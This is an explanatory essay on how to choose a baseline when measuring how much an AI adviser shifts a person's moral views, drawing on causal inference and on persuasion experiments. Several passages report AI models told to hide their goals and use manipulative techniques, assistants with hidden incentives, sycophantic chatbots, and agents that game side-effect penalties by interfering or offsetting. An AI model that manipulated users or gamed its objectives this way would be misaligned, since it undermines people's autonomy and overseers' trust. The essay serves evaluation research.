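# Choosing the Baseline for Measuring an AI Adviser's Influence on a Person's Views

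## What it means to measure an adviser's influence on a view

Measuring an AI adviser's influence on a person means estimating how different the person's view is because they consulted it. An adviser here is any AI system that a person consults while forming a view, whether a general chatbot such as ChatGPT or a system built for the purpose. The estimate compares the view the person ends up with to the view they would have held had they done something else instead. This alternative is called the baseline, or control. The same conversation can appear to have a strong influence under one baseline and none under another.

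Suppose Ruth is wondering whether it is wrong to eat meat. On a scale from 0 (not wrong at all) to 100 (always wrong), she rates it 40. She discusses the question with an adviser for 15 minutes and then rates it 50. Her shift, the change in her stated view, is 10 points. Measuring the adviser's influence means working out how much of that shift the adviser caused.

That depends on where Ruth would otherwise be. If fifteen minutes alone with the question would have taken her to 44, the adviser added 6 points. If she would have reached 50 anyway, it added nothing. If she would have drifted down to 35, the adviser made a difference of 15 points, which is more than the whole shift, so it no longer makes sense to ask what share of the shift it caused. An adviser can even influence someone whose view does not move. If Ruth had been on her way to 50 and the adviser had talked her back to 40, her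 shift would be zero and the adviser's effect minus 10. It is therefore safer to measure the effect in points than as a fraction of the shift.

### Two possible views, one of them observed

Statisticians handle this with potential outcomes. Ruth has two, the view she would hold after the adviser (A) and the view she would hold after the alternative (B). The adviser's effect on her, relative to that alternative, is A − B. In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, the best-known statement of this framework, Holland (1986) stressed that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause, an idea he found missing even from Hume's analysis of causation. The phrase "the effect of the adviser" is therefore incomplete unless an alternative is specified.

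Ruth spends her quarter of an hour only once, so either A or B happens, and nobody can observe the difference between them. Holland named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Even Ruth has to guess about B if a researcher asks her how much the adviser changed her mind.

Averages offer a way out. Writing E for the average over a population,

average effect = E(A − B) = E(A) − E(B).

The right-hand side contains two separate averages, and different people can supply them. Suppose, impossibly, that a researcher could see both potential views for each of four people:

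| Person | Before | After the adviser (A) | After the alternative (B) | Effect (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 40 | 50 | 44 | +6 |
| Omar | 60 | 58 | 58 | 0 |
| Ines | 30 | 42 | 34 | +8 |
| Paul | 70 | 66 | 68 | −2 |
| Average | 50 | 54 | 51 | +3 |

In a real study, the researcher sees only A or only B for each person. She randomly assigns two people to the adviser arm and two to the control arm (an arm is one of the groups in an experiment), then subtracts the control arm's average final view from the adviser arm's. The six possible assignments give differences of −17, −6, 3, 3, 12 and 23. A single difference may be badly wrong, but the six average exactly 3, the true average effect. Random assignment identifies the effect in the sense that the estimates are right on average and, with hundreds of people instead of four, cluster near the true value. Comparing shifts instead of final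 views reduces the scatter, because subtracting each person's starting view removes much of the chance difference between the arms. The same six assignments then give −7, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 13, which also average 3. An experiment therefore estimates the effect as the average shift in the adviser arm minus the average shift in the control arm.

The lots matter because they have no connection with A or B. If people choose for themselves whether to consult an adviser, that connection comes back. Holland gives the size of the error for the simple case in which the effect is the same for everyone:

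observed difference = average effect + {E(B) among those who consulted − E(B) among those who did not}.

Suppose the adviser raises each user's rating by 3 points. The people who seek it out already have qualms about meat and would have reached 55 without it, while everyone else reaches 45. The observed difference between the groups is 58 − 45, or 13 points, but 10 of those points would exist without the adviser.

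Holland points out that when effects vary widely, the average may be irrelevant to any particular person, however carefully one estimates it. For example, an adviser that moved half its users up 10 points and the other half down 10 would have an average effect of zero. This could plausibly happen with chatbots that tend to agree with their users, since agreement can push people further in the direction they already leaned. Estimating the effect separately for people who started on each side can partly check for this.

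### Why before and after is not enough

It is tempting to skip the control arm and report the shift alone. Writing P for the view a person held beforehand, the average shift among people who consulted the adviser breaks into two parts:

E(A − P) = E(A − B) + E(B − P).

The average shift in people's views is the adviser's effect plus how far they would have moved under the alternative. In the table, the average shift of 4 points is an effect of 3 plus a movement of 1 that would have happened anyway. A control arm measures that movement so that the researcher can subtract it. Without a control arm, the researcher must assume that the movement is zero.

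Holland names two conditions under which measuring the same unit twice, first under the control condition and then under the treatment, reveals the treatment's effect. The first is temporal stability, which means that the response to the control condition is the same whenever that condition occurs. The second is causal transience, which means that going through the control condition and being measured doesn't change the later response to the treatment. A working light switch meets both conditions, but we can't safely assume that a moral view meets either. Ruth's view may drift with the news or a dinner conversation, and answers on a 100-point scale vary when the question is repeated. Asking her for a first rating may also start her thinking about meat, or give her a position that she then wants to stay consistent with.

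### Five alternatives, five estimands

A study's estimand is the exact quantity it sets out to estimate, including the comparison it makes. In *What Is Your Estimand?*, Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart (2021) ask researchers to state the estimand without reference to any statistical model, before discussing how to estimate it. *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), trial design guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, defines the idea in more detail. Its definition of an estimand includes the alternative condition, along with the treatment, the population, the outcome variable and the way of summarising that variable.

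The guidance also calls for researchers to decide in advance how to account for events that occur after treatment starts, such as a patient taking an additional drug. In an experiment on an AI adviser, a comparable event is someone in the control arm asking a chatbot. One estimand is the effect of providing the adviser, regardless of what else people use. Another is the effect that providing it would have if nobody in the control arm could use an AI system. Where chatbots are widely used, these two effects may differ greatly.

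For an AI adviser there are five main candidates for the alternative:

- With no assistance, the person thinks alone or does something unrelated for the same length of time.
- With web search or reading material, they look into the question for themselves.
- A human expert can take the adviser's place in the conversation.
- So can a differently tuned model, which is another AI system or the same one with different training or instructions.
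- The last is a reflection estimate: an estimate, with a range, of the view the person would reach after careful and well-informed thought.

Using each of these as B in the formula gives five different quantities, and a study that measures one of them does not measure the other four, even imprecisely. The reflection estimate also differs in kind from the rest. Holland's framework requires that every person could in principle undergo either condition. A researcher can send Ruth to a search engine or an ethicist, but cannot put her through ideal reflection and record the view she reaches. Researchers have to estimate that baseline some other way, and any uncertainty in the estimate carries over to the comparison.

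The choice of baseline also affects how one judges the result. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) argues that a persuasive model is neither good nor bad in itself, and that its net effect depends on how good its information is compared with people's other sources. The number of points by which a view shifts therefore does not show whether the adviser steered the person or helped them.

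### When the treatment is a conversation

Each person helps shape the conversation that then influences them, so talking to an adviser differs from taking a pill that is the same for everyone. The discussion so far has ignored this difference. Fresh and Shin (2026) work out what it means for experiments in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*

In the running example, a researcher wants to know whether incivility in political talk changes people's attitudes to democratic institutions, and randomly assigns participants to a civil or an uncivil chatbot. A 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll both get the uncivil one, which opens both conversations in the same way. The therapist steers the exchange towards civility, and the chatbot, which learned its patterns from human text, responds much as a person would, so the transcript ends up fairly polite. The troll replies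 at once with an insult, and the conversation escalates. The two participants had the same assignment but very different conversations, because of traits that probably also affect how each of them regards democratic institutions.

Random assignment still identifies the effect of drawing the uncivil chatbot. It does not identify the effect of incivility. A researcher who sorted the transcripts by rudeness and compared attitudes across them would largely be comparing trolls with therapists. Fresh and Shin separate a whole family of estimands along these lines. Applied to an adviser, the main ones are these:

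| What varies | Question | Does random assignment to an adviser identify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | What happens to people who get this adviser rather than the alternative? | Yes |
| Policy (the rule that turns the conversation so far into the next message) | What happens if one system goes into use rather than another? | Yes, if the system behaves consistently throughout the study |
| Opening message | Does the way the adviser begins matter? | Only if the researcher randomises the opening itself |
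| A later message | Would a different reply at this point have changed the outcome? | No, because the person's own messages shaped what came before |
| The whole conversation, or a feature of it | Did this argument, or this tone, move people? | No |

The condition in the second row can easily fail. A company may update its model halfway through a study, or the system may carry over what it learned from earlier participants. In either case, people in the same arm have not all used the same adviser.

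Ruth's case is similar. She asks for the best arguments on each side, while another participant asks the same adviser to confirm that there is nothing wrong with a steak. If the people whose transcripts mention animal suffering moved furthest, the researcher cannot conclude that the argument from suffering moved them, since people with qualms are more likely to bring suffering up. Fresh and Shin suggest randomising within the conversation, for instance by drawing lots at a chosen turn to decide which reply the person gets. That identifies the effect of the reply among conversations that reach such a point, but it does not isolate the effect of one feature of the reply, because an argument about suffering may also be longer or more emotional than the reply it replaces.

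*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of joint production. Participants decided how to divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. When the researchers put the decision to the model directly, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In live conversations, it named a figure about two-thirds of the time, and the donations it suggested averaged £36.7. The researchers explain the difference by saying that the model accommodated the user's perspective. Whatever the mechanism, a model's answer in isolation is a poor guide to the advice it gives a person, and therefore to its influence on that person.

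For judging an adviser, the assignment effect is usually close to what a researcher wants to know, although Fresh and Shin remark that it is often not what researchers ultimately care about. Someone deciding whether to offer a system to the public wants to know what happens to people who are given it, however they use it. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), an experiment in which an AI system withheld its advice on some tasks, similarly defines its estimand as the effect of the whole regime rather than of any particular rule for withholding advice. It is an overreach, however, to explain the result of such a study by the adviser's arguments or tone.

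### Moral questions and the missing answer key

In a May 2026 poll reported in *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), 65% of US adults had used a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Some people also consult these models on moral questions. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) classified 68,000 prompts from public usage data and found that people increasingly treat the models as authorities on subjective personal questions, including normative judgments, often without noticing. Users in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) describe thinking through ethical dilemmas with a chatbot. In a small experiment, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot instructed to shift moral judgments did so, while a control agent did not. An average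 effect of 2 points would be too small for Ruth to notice, but as Maier and colleagues observe of donations, small systematic differences in advice can change behaviour across a population.

On a factual question, a researcher can check the final view against the truth, so a poorly chosen baseline does limited damage. Whether it is wrong to eat meat has no agreed answer, so the researcher has to rely mostly on the comparison with the baseline, and little else would reveal a bad choice. Most of the measured evidence concerns political opinions. Political questions also lack agreed answers, but they involve party loyalties and years of campaigning, so the size of an effect on a policy question may poorly predict the effect on a question like Ruth's.

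## Deciding which question the comparison must answer

The first step in choosing a baseline is to write down the decision that the result will inform. If a library is deciding whether to offer the adviser on its public computers, next to the search engine, the control should be search, because that is what visitors would use instead. A general question such as "How much does this adviser influence people?" is too vague to determine the control. A good statement of the decision says who is deciding, what the options are and how large a difference would change the choice. Researchers should write it before they collect data, so that they can't later pick whichever comparison makes the adviser look best or worst.

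Each of the five baselines suits a different kind of decision:

| Example of a decision | Question | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A broadcaster is considering a notice that its chatbot may affect opinions | Does using the adviser change views at all? | No assistance |
| A library is considering an adviser alongside its search engine | Does it change views more than what people would otherwise use? | Web search or reading material |
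| A hospital is considering an adviser for patients who now see its ethicist | Does it change views more than human advice that people already accept? | Human expert |
| A developer is considering the release of a retrained version | Is the change due to how this model was tuned? | Differently tuned model |
| Someone is considering whether to rely on an adviser for moral choices with lasting consequences | Does it leave people where they would want to be? | Reflection estimate |

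One experiment can include several controls. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), each participant made some decisions without talking to an AI and others after talking to either a chatbot that imitated ordinary consumer products or the same chatbot with an extra instruction to help them feel confident in the way they were leaning. An employer deciding whether staff should use chatbots at all needs to compare the ordinary chatbot with no conversation. The chatbot's developer, choosing between two sets of instructions, needs to compare the two chatbots.

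A control that doesn't match the question can mislead even in a large and careful study. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested whether Google's Gemini 3 Pro could change the beliefs of 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India about public policy, investments and health supplements. The model argued for one side and hid its goal, while the control group read cards that also argued for one side. The experiment therefore measures how much more the chatbot changed people's beliefs than the cards did, not the chatbot's total effect.

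The chatbot had its weakest effects on health topics, where one version of it was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing beliefs. But the health cards, which the researchers presented as focus group reviews, were unusually persuasive, and Akbulut and colleagues note that this could partly explain the chatbot's weaker effects. A regulator who concluded from these results that chatbots have little influence on health beliefs would be using a study designed for the second question in the table to answer the first.

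### Why no control is neutral

Researchers who study recommender systems, which choose what people see on platforms such as YouTube, have looked for a neutral baseline that every study could use. Each candidate turned out to involve a judgment about which changes are acceptable.

The simplest candidate is the person's starting view. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) uses it, measuring how far people move from their own earlier answer towards or away from the AI's position. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) reject the starting state as a baseline for harm. One reason is that people's views drift anyway, which a control arm can account for. The other is that many changes are good, as when a news recommender keeps someone informed by updating their beliefs. Even if Ruth would have stayed at her rating of 40 without the AI, treating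 40 as the standard would count any change as harm, including one that came from learning something.

The starting view also depends on when the measuring begins. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with Bob, whom a recommender can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob at first wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, but after he becomes a conspiracy theorist he wants it always to show them. If the designer records Bob's preferences at the start and the system follows them, it protects him from conspiracy theories. If the designer records them a month too late, the system keeps him a conspiracy theorist, even if he would otherwise have given up those beliefs.

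A more promising baseline is how people would change without the system. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, call these changes "natural preference shifts". Their ideal is a user who knows about everything on offer, can take it all in and has full control over how their preferences develop. Since no such user exists, they substitute an ordinary user whose recommender picks items at random, which removes its power to select.

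They then measure how far a real recommender moves people from this baseline. For each item a user chooses, they take its value under the user's current preferences and subtract the value it would have had under the baseline preferences. They add up these differences over time. The total is large when a system has made people want things they would not otherwise have wanted.

The researchers tested the measure on simulated users. They trained one recommender only to maximise long-term engagement, and a penalised version that had to do well by the users' current preferences, their initial preferences and their natural preference shifts, all at once. The last two columns below show the first score minus the baseline scores.

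| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural shifts | Distance from initial preferences | Distance from natural shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 7.57 | 8.58 |
| Penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | −0.93 | 0.71 |

The unpenalised recommender scored highest on engagement, but the items users chose would have had slightly negative value for them by either baseline. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30% and removed nearly all of the distance. The negative distance means that the items suited users' original tastes better than their current ones, so the measure is not a distance in the ordinary sense. The improvement is unsurprising, because the researchers trained the penalised system on the same scores they used to judge it. The simulated users also changed their preferences according to an assumed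 rule, which real people may not follow.

The difference between the ideal baseline and its stand-in is more useful for choosing a baseline than the scores. The ideal, an all-knowing user in full control of their own development, is similar to a reflection estimate. The stand-in, a user who sees random items, has neither that knowledge nor that control and is similar to a baseline of no assistance. The two belong to different rows of the table of questions, but both are called "natural". The measure penalises a recommender for leading people away from the random stand-in, even if it leads them towards what the all-knowing user would prefer. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues accept that their approach will penalise some safe systems.

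Random selection does not remove influence either. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) discuss "delicate" states, meaning things such as political beliefs that are easy to manipulate and for which it is hard to specify a good outcome. They want to train systems that have no incentive to control such states. To do this, they evaluate the system as if the delicate state had followed its "natural distribution", which is the way it would have developed under some default behaviour. They suggest three ways to estimate it, each of which has a counterpart in the study of advisers:

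- Simulate what would happen under a trusted default policy. A control arm does the same job with real people.
- Apply a rule for how the state usually changes. For Ruth, this could be a forecast from surveys of how opinions about meat have drifted.
- Hold the state fixed at its current value, which amounts to using the starting view.

Farquhar and colleagues regard the default policy as the most principled baseline. In their simulated recommender, all three baselines reduced the drift in users' preferences by similar amounts. However, preferences drifted even when the recommendations were random, because the simulation assumed that people become more interested in whatever they see. If real people respond this way, a random recommender would influence them too.

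"Without the system" is also ambiguous. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that the absence of a recommender could mean random posts, posts in order of time, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all. They also ask what to conclude if people's natural shifts would make them more polarised. Using those shifts as the baseline would then mean accepting the polarisation as a standard.

### When doing nothing is the wrong comparison

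Research on the side effects of AI agents shows in more detail how a baseline can go wrong. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) wanted agents to complete a task without needlessly disrupting their surroundings. They penalised an agent according to how far the world's state differed from a baseline state, and tried three baselines in small simulated worlds.

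The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi towards a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal that doesn't require touching the sushi. Once the person eats the sushi, the world no longer matches its starting state and the agent is penalised, so the agent can avoid the penalty by taking the sushi off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues tried three ways of measuring the difference between states, and with two of them the agents learned to do this. They call the behaviour interference. An adviser trained to keep people at their starting views would have a similar incentive to prevent Ruth from changing her mind for any reason, including reading a good book.

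The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. This solves the sushi problem, since the person would have eaten the sushi anyway. But in another test, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a departure from it. Several versions of the penalty led to what the researchers call offsetting, in which the agent took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and put the vase back on to be smashed.

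Suppose Ruth is mistaken about how a farm treats its hens, and the adviser corrects her. Without assistance, she would still be mistaken. A measure that counts every departure from the no-assistance control as a fault will count the correction as a fault, and an adviser trained on that measure could score better by restoring her false belief.

The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, given everything that has already happened. It avoided both interference and offsetting in these tests, but it handles delayed effects poorly. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage has become part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate the future from both states and compare what follows. An experiment that randomly replaced one of the adviser's messages and measured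 Ruth's view immediately would have the same problem. If the message recommended a book that changed her mind a week later, the experiment would miss that change.

Even the stepwise baseline assumes that doing nothing is harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road. Doing nothing at any moment would crash the car and spill the coffee in it, so the agent incurs no penalty for spilling the coffee. Likewise, if Ruth would otherwise have watched a misleading video, an adviser that misleads her equally badly has no effect relative to the video. The estimate of zero is correct and useful for deciding whether the adviser makes matters worse, but it isn't evidence that the adviser is sound.

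### A rule in two parts

Judging an adviser requires checking first whether its effect relative to a control is large enough to matter, and then whether that effect moves the person's views towards or away from the reflection estimate. The second check is needed because an effect relative to a control does not show whether the influence was good.

For the size of the effect, the researcher needs a margin, the largest difference from the baseline that counts as too small to matter. It has to come from the decision, and the researcher has to fix it before seeing the data. An estimated effect comes with a range of uncertainty, so there are three possible results:

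- If the whole range lies beyond the margin, the adviser has a meaningful influence relative to that control.
- If the whole range lies within the margin, in both directions, the influence is negligible.
- If the range crosses the margin, the data do not settle the matter.

A test of statistical significance cannot replace this step. A half-point difference may be statistically significant in a very large study and still not matter to anyone, while a 10-point difference may not be significant in a small study.

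For the direction, let R be a person's reflection estimate, and let A and B be their two potential views, as before. Compare two average distances:

change in distance = E|A − R| − E|B − R|.

If the result is negative, the adviser leaves people closer to their reflection estimates than the alternative does, so its influence counts as help. A positive result counts as steering, which means moving someone away from where a justified baseline would have left them. The reflection estimate serves as that baseline here. The other four controls describe what people would otherwise have used, which may be no better than the adviser.

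Random assignment identifies this quantity just as it identifies the average effect. The researcher averages the distances in each arm and subtracts, provided that the arm a person is in doesn't affect the reflection estimates. Using distances also accounts for an adviser that pushes someone in the right direction but too far.

Averaging people's views before measuring their distance from the baseline can hide harm. Suppose two people would settle on 20 and 80 after careful reflection. If an adviser leaves both at 50, their average is the same as it would be after reflection, but each person is 30 points from the view they would have settled on.

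Because R is a range, the influence may count as help at one end and as steering at the other. In that case, its direction is unresolved. Without any reflection estimate, researchers can still establish that an adviser has a meaningful influence, but they have no basis for calling it steering or help.

The reflection estimate also involves a value judgment. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) observe in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that idealised preferences are usually those a person would have with full information, rational reflection, no pressure and enough time. Choosing these conditions expresses a preference about which of one's preferences should count. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the emotional parts of their lives, and Ruth might trust what she felt on a visit to a slaughterhouse more than what she concluded through quiet reflection.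 A reflection estimate has the advantage of making the value judgment explicit, so people can dispute it.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues propose a standard that does not require choosing one privileged set of preferences. They call a system unambiguously desirable if every version of the person that could result would consider it at least as good as having no system. For Ruth, the adviser would have to be acceptable both to the Ruth who keeps eating meat and to the Ruth who gives it up. The standard offers strong protection, but the researchers acknowledge that in many settings only doing nothing satisfies it. On a contested moral question, it could rule out good teaching along with manipulation.

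### Whether steering lies in the outcome or the method

The two-part rule judges an adviser by where people end up. A rival view defines steering by the method, such as deception or pressure, whatever the result. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes process harm, which comes from the way a system influences someone, from outcome harm, which comes from the result. In this scheme, manipulation always causes process harm because it damages a person's autonomy or the integrity of their thinking. Rational persuasion causes no process harm, but either can cause outcome harm.

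The case for judging the method does not depend on any reflection estimate. A lie bypasses a person's judgment even when it leads them to a sound conclusion. Franklin and colleagues argue that people have preferences about how their preferences form, as well as about what those preferences are. Judging the method also has a practical advantage, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, because a developer can observe a model's behaviour before release, whereas its effects on the public come later. The EU's AI Act combines the two approaches by prohibiting subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

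The evidence suggests that bad methods do not reliably produce large shifts, so the choice between the two views matters in practice. Akbulut and colleagues gave the model a hidden goal in both of their chatbot arms, but told it to use manipulative techniques in only one. In the policy experiments, 30.3% of its responses in that arm contained at least one such technique, against 8.8% in the other. Yet the two arms often did not differ significantly in how many people changed their beliefs or acted on them. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change.

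The lack of a significant difference does not show that the two arms had similar effects. The finding about fear and guilt comes from comparing conversations that the participants themselves helped shape, and a model may appeal to fear more often with people who are already resisting it. Still, the rate of manipulative techniques tripled without an obvious gain in persuasion, which is good evidence that one measure cannot substitute for the other.

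Both views are hardest to apply when a true, well-argued case changes someone's views a lot. Experiments on conspiracy beliefs come close to this. *Just the Facts* (2026) builds on earlier work in which conversations with an AI system reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. It varies what the system says and how it presents itself to find out which ingredients matter, and includes a control conversation about an irrelevant topic. On the method-based view, if the system relies on accurate facts and sound reasons, it is persuading people rather than steering them, even if their belief falls by 50 points. The two-part rule leads to the same conclusion for a different reason. A well-informed person would probably reject the conspiracy theory on reflection, so the shift is help, and a larger shift may be more help.

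The method-based view and the two-part rule give different verdicts when the adviser's case is true but one-sided. Suppose the adviser openly sets out the six best arguments against eating meat, all of them sound, and Ruth moves from 40 to 85. If she had also heard the best replies, she would have settled at 55. On the method-based view, the adviser did nothing objectionable, since it told no lies and left her free to weigh the arguments. Under the two-part rule, the adviser has steered her if she would have reached 44 on her own, because 85 is further from 55 than 44 is.

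A defender of the method-based view could answer that selecting facts can itself be manipulative. Carroll, Chan and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to stop you boarding a plane by telling you about recent crashes. Every statement is true, but together they give a false impression of the danger. This answer applies only when the selection misleads, so it doesn't cover an adviser that says plainly that it is presenting one side.

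The two-part rule has the opposite weakness. If a lie about slaughterhouses took Ruth from 44 to exactly 55, the rule would count it as help. One could reply that a view resting on a lie may collapse when she discovers the truth, but she may never discover it. Assuming that the effect is beyond the margin, the two views compare as follows:

| What moved the person | Two-part rule | Method-based view |
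|---|---|---|
| A true and well-argued case, towards the reflection estimate | Help | Persuasion |
| A true but one-sided case, away from the reflection estimate | Steering | Persuasion, possibly with a harmful outcome |
| Deception or pressure, towards the reflection estimate | Help | Steering |
| Deception or pressure, away from the reflection estimate | Steering | Steering |

The disagreement in the second row is partly about words, because El-Sayed and colleagues accept that rational persuasion can have harmful outcomes. The third row is a real conflict of values, which no measurement will resolve. The safest course for someone judging an adviser is to apply the two-part rule and to record deception and pressure separately, counting them as faults even when the outcome is good.

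An experiment can also vary the method itself between arms. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), participants rated a belief from 0 to 100 before and after talking to an assistant that had a hidden incentive in some arms and none in others. Comparing those arms estimates how many points the hidden incentive adds to the shift in belief. The baseline is the assistant without the incentive, so the comparison excludes any influence the two assistants share.

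## Comparing with no assistance

To capture the whole of an adviser's influence, including any part that it shares with other AI systems, researchers compare it with no assistance. Four different baselines go by that name:

- the person's own earlier answer
- a group that does nothing between its two answers
- a group that thinks or writes about the question alone for as long as the conversations last
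- an active control, which is a group that does something similar to using the adviser, usually chatting with an AI about an unrelated topic such as cats and dogs

### What each version removes

A person's views can shift because of what the adviser says, but also because time passes or because they are asked the same question again. A conversation makes people put effort into thinking about the question, which can change their answer. Talking to a chatbot about any topic could shift their views too, if it puts them in a more agreeable mood.

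Suppose that people shift by 10 points on average after consulting an adviser. Of these, 1 point comes from passing time and repeated questioning, 3 from thinking about the question, 1 from contact with a chatbot and 5 from what the adviser says. The four baselines then give four different effects:

| Baseline | Removed from the effect | Left in the effect | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own earlier answer | Differences in where people started | All four causes | 10 |
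| Doing nothing | Passing time, repeated questioning | Thinking, contact with a chatbot, what the adviser says | 9 |
| Thinking or writing alone | Passing time, repeated questioning, thinking | Contact with a chatbot, what the adviser says | 6 |
| Unrelated chat with an AI | Passing time, repeated questioning, contact with a chatbot | Thinking, what the adviser says | 8 |

None of them isolates the 5 points that come from what the adviser says. Comparing with people who think alone removes the effect of thinking but not the effect of contact with a chatbot, and comparing with people who have an unrelated chat does the reverse, so neither control is stricter overall. In practice, the effects may also not simply add together, since someone who has thought hard about a question may be easier or harder to persuade.

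A comparison group that does nothing is difficult to arrange. If people give their second answer straight away, they remember the first. If they wait for 15 minutes, they may think about the question or look it up on their phones. Giving them an unrelated task between the two answers largely avoids both problems.

### Experiments with an unrelated chat

In an early example, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and rate their belief from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds of conversation, while the control group had a similar conversation with it about a neutral topic. In two experiments, with 2,190 believers in all, belief fell by 16.8 and 12.3 points more in the treated group than in the control group.

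The control group was necessary because the researchers included only people who rated their belief at 50 or above. Someone whose belief is usually around 48 would qualify if they happened to answer 55, but their next answer would probably be lower even without treatment. This effect, called regression to the mean, turned out to be small. Belief in the control groups fell by 1% and 3% of its starting level, compared with 21% and 19% in the treated groups. In *Just the Facts*, the 2026 follow-up, belief fell by 14.6 points among 336 people who discussed their theory with a newer model and by 1.4 points among 203 who discussed something else.

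Using people's own earlier answers as the baseline would therefore have overstated the effect by only about a tenth. But the error matters more when the effect is smaller. If views changed by 2 points after people talked to an ordinary adviser, a drift of 1.4 points would account for most of the change. The first experiment in *Just the Facts* had no unrelated chat for comparison. In one arm, the AI was instructed to persuade people without using evidence or reasoning, and belief fell by 3.8 points. If the drift was 1.4 points there too, more than a third of the fall was not caused by what the AI said.

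The largest experiments also use an unrelated chat as the control. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on UK adults. They report 76,977 participants across three studies, but many people took part more than once, and they count 42,357 individuals. Participants rated a political position on a 0–100 scale before and after talking for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them of it. Most of the control group instead chatted with an AI about one of eight topics, including dogs, office work and iPhones. In the first study, a fifth of the control group read a non-political message rather than chatting.

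On average, the persuasive conversations moved views 9.4 points further than the control. Leading models of the time had effects of 8.6 to 11.8 points without extra training in persuasion, and the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions reached 15.9. These figures measure the effect of systems told to argue for one side. Ruth's adviser has no such instructions, so its effect could be much smaller.

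The same kind of control can measure influence on actions. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which AI models tried to persuade UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons and the treatment of pigs. The control group chatted with an AI about fluoride, recycling, antibiotics or artificial sweeteners. Asking people beforehand how much they support a petition is of little use here, because their ratings don't show who would have signed anyway. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment (8,000 participants) and by 19.7 points in the second (9,950 participants).

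Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found that the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures, and that the two effects were not significantly correlated in either experiment. A study that measures only views can therefore miss influence on what people do, even if it has a suitable control.

The unrelated topic also needs to be chosen carefully. A chat about recycling could make people more willing to sign a petition to protect trees, which would make the persuasive conversation look less effective than it was. *Just the Facts* spread this risk by randomly assigning people in its control group to one of three topics: cats and dogs, firefighters, or experiences of the American medical system. The medical topic might still make someone who believes in a medical conspiracy more suspicious. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) likewise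 had its control group discuss a neutral, non-political topic with an AI.

People may also be more willing to finish a chat about dogs than an argument about politics. In the second study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 1.5% of the control group left before the final rating, compared with 4.9% of those assigned to GPT-4.5. If the people who leave are mostly those who were resisting, the study will overstate how persuasive the model is. The researchers repeated their analysis assuming that nobody who left had changed their mind, and the main results held.

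### Why thinking alone is not inert

Experiments by the psychologist Abraham Tesser and others in the 1970s suggest that merely thinking about something, without learning anything new, can make a person's views more extreme, which is known as the mere-thought effect. In *Thought and Number of Cognitions as Determinants of Attitude Change*, Tesser and Cowan (1975) gave 64 students short descriptions of fictitious people and asked how much they liked each one, from −7 to +7. The students then either thought about the person for 90 seconds or spent the time on a general knowledge questionnaire. When they rated the person again, 52.3% of the ratings had become more extreme after thinking, against 39.1% after the questionnaire. Students who had time to think tended to like the likeable people more and the dislikeable people less.

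Tesser and Cowan attribute this to the new thoughts people generate, which tend to agree with their first impression. Such thoughts should come more easily when someone knows little to begin with, and the results fit this prediction. With four-adjective descriptions, the average rating became 0.53 points more extreme after thinking and 0.34 points less extreme after the questionnaire. The gap between the two would be about 6 points on a 0–100 scale. With eight adjectives, there was no gap.

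Ruth knows far more about meat than eight adjectives could convey, so thinking alone may barely change her views. On the other hand, Tesser and Cowan report that earlier experiments by Tesser and Conlee also found the effect for political and social issues, and that it became more likely the longer people thought. Results from ninety seconds of thought may therefore be a poor guide to what happens after fifteen minutes.

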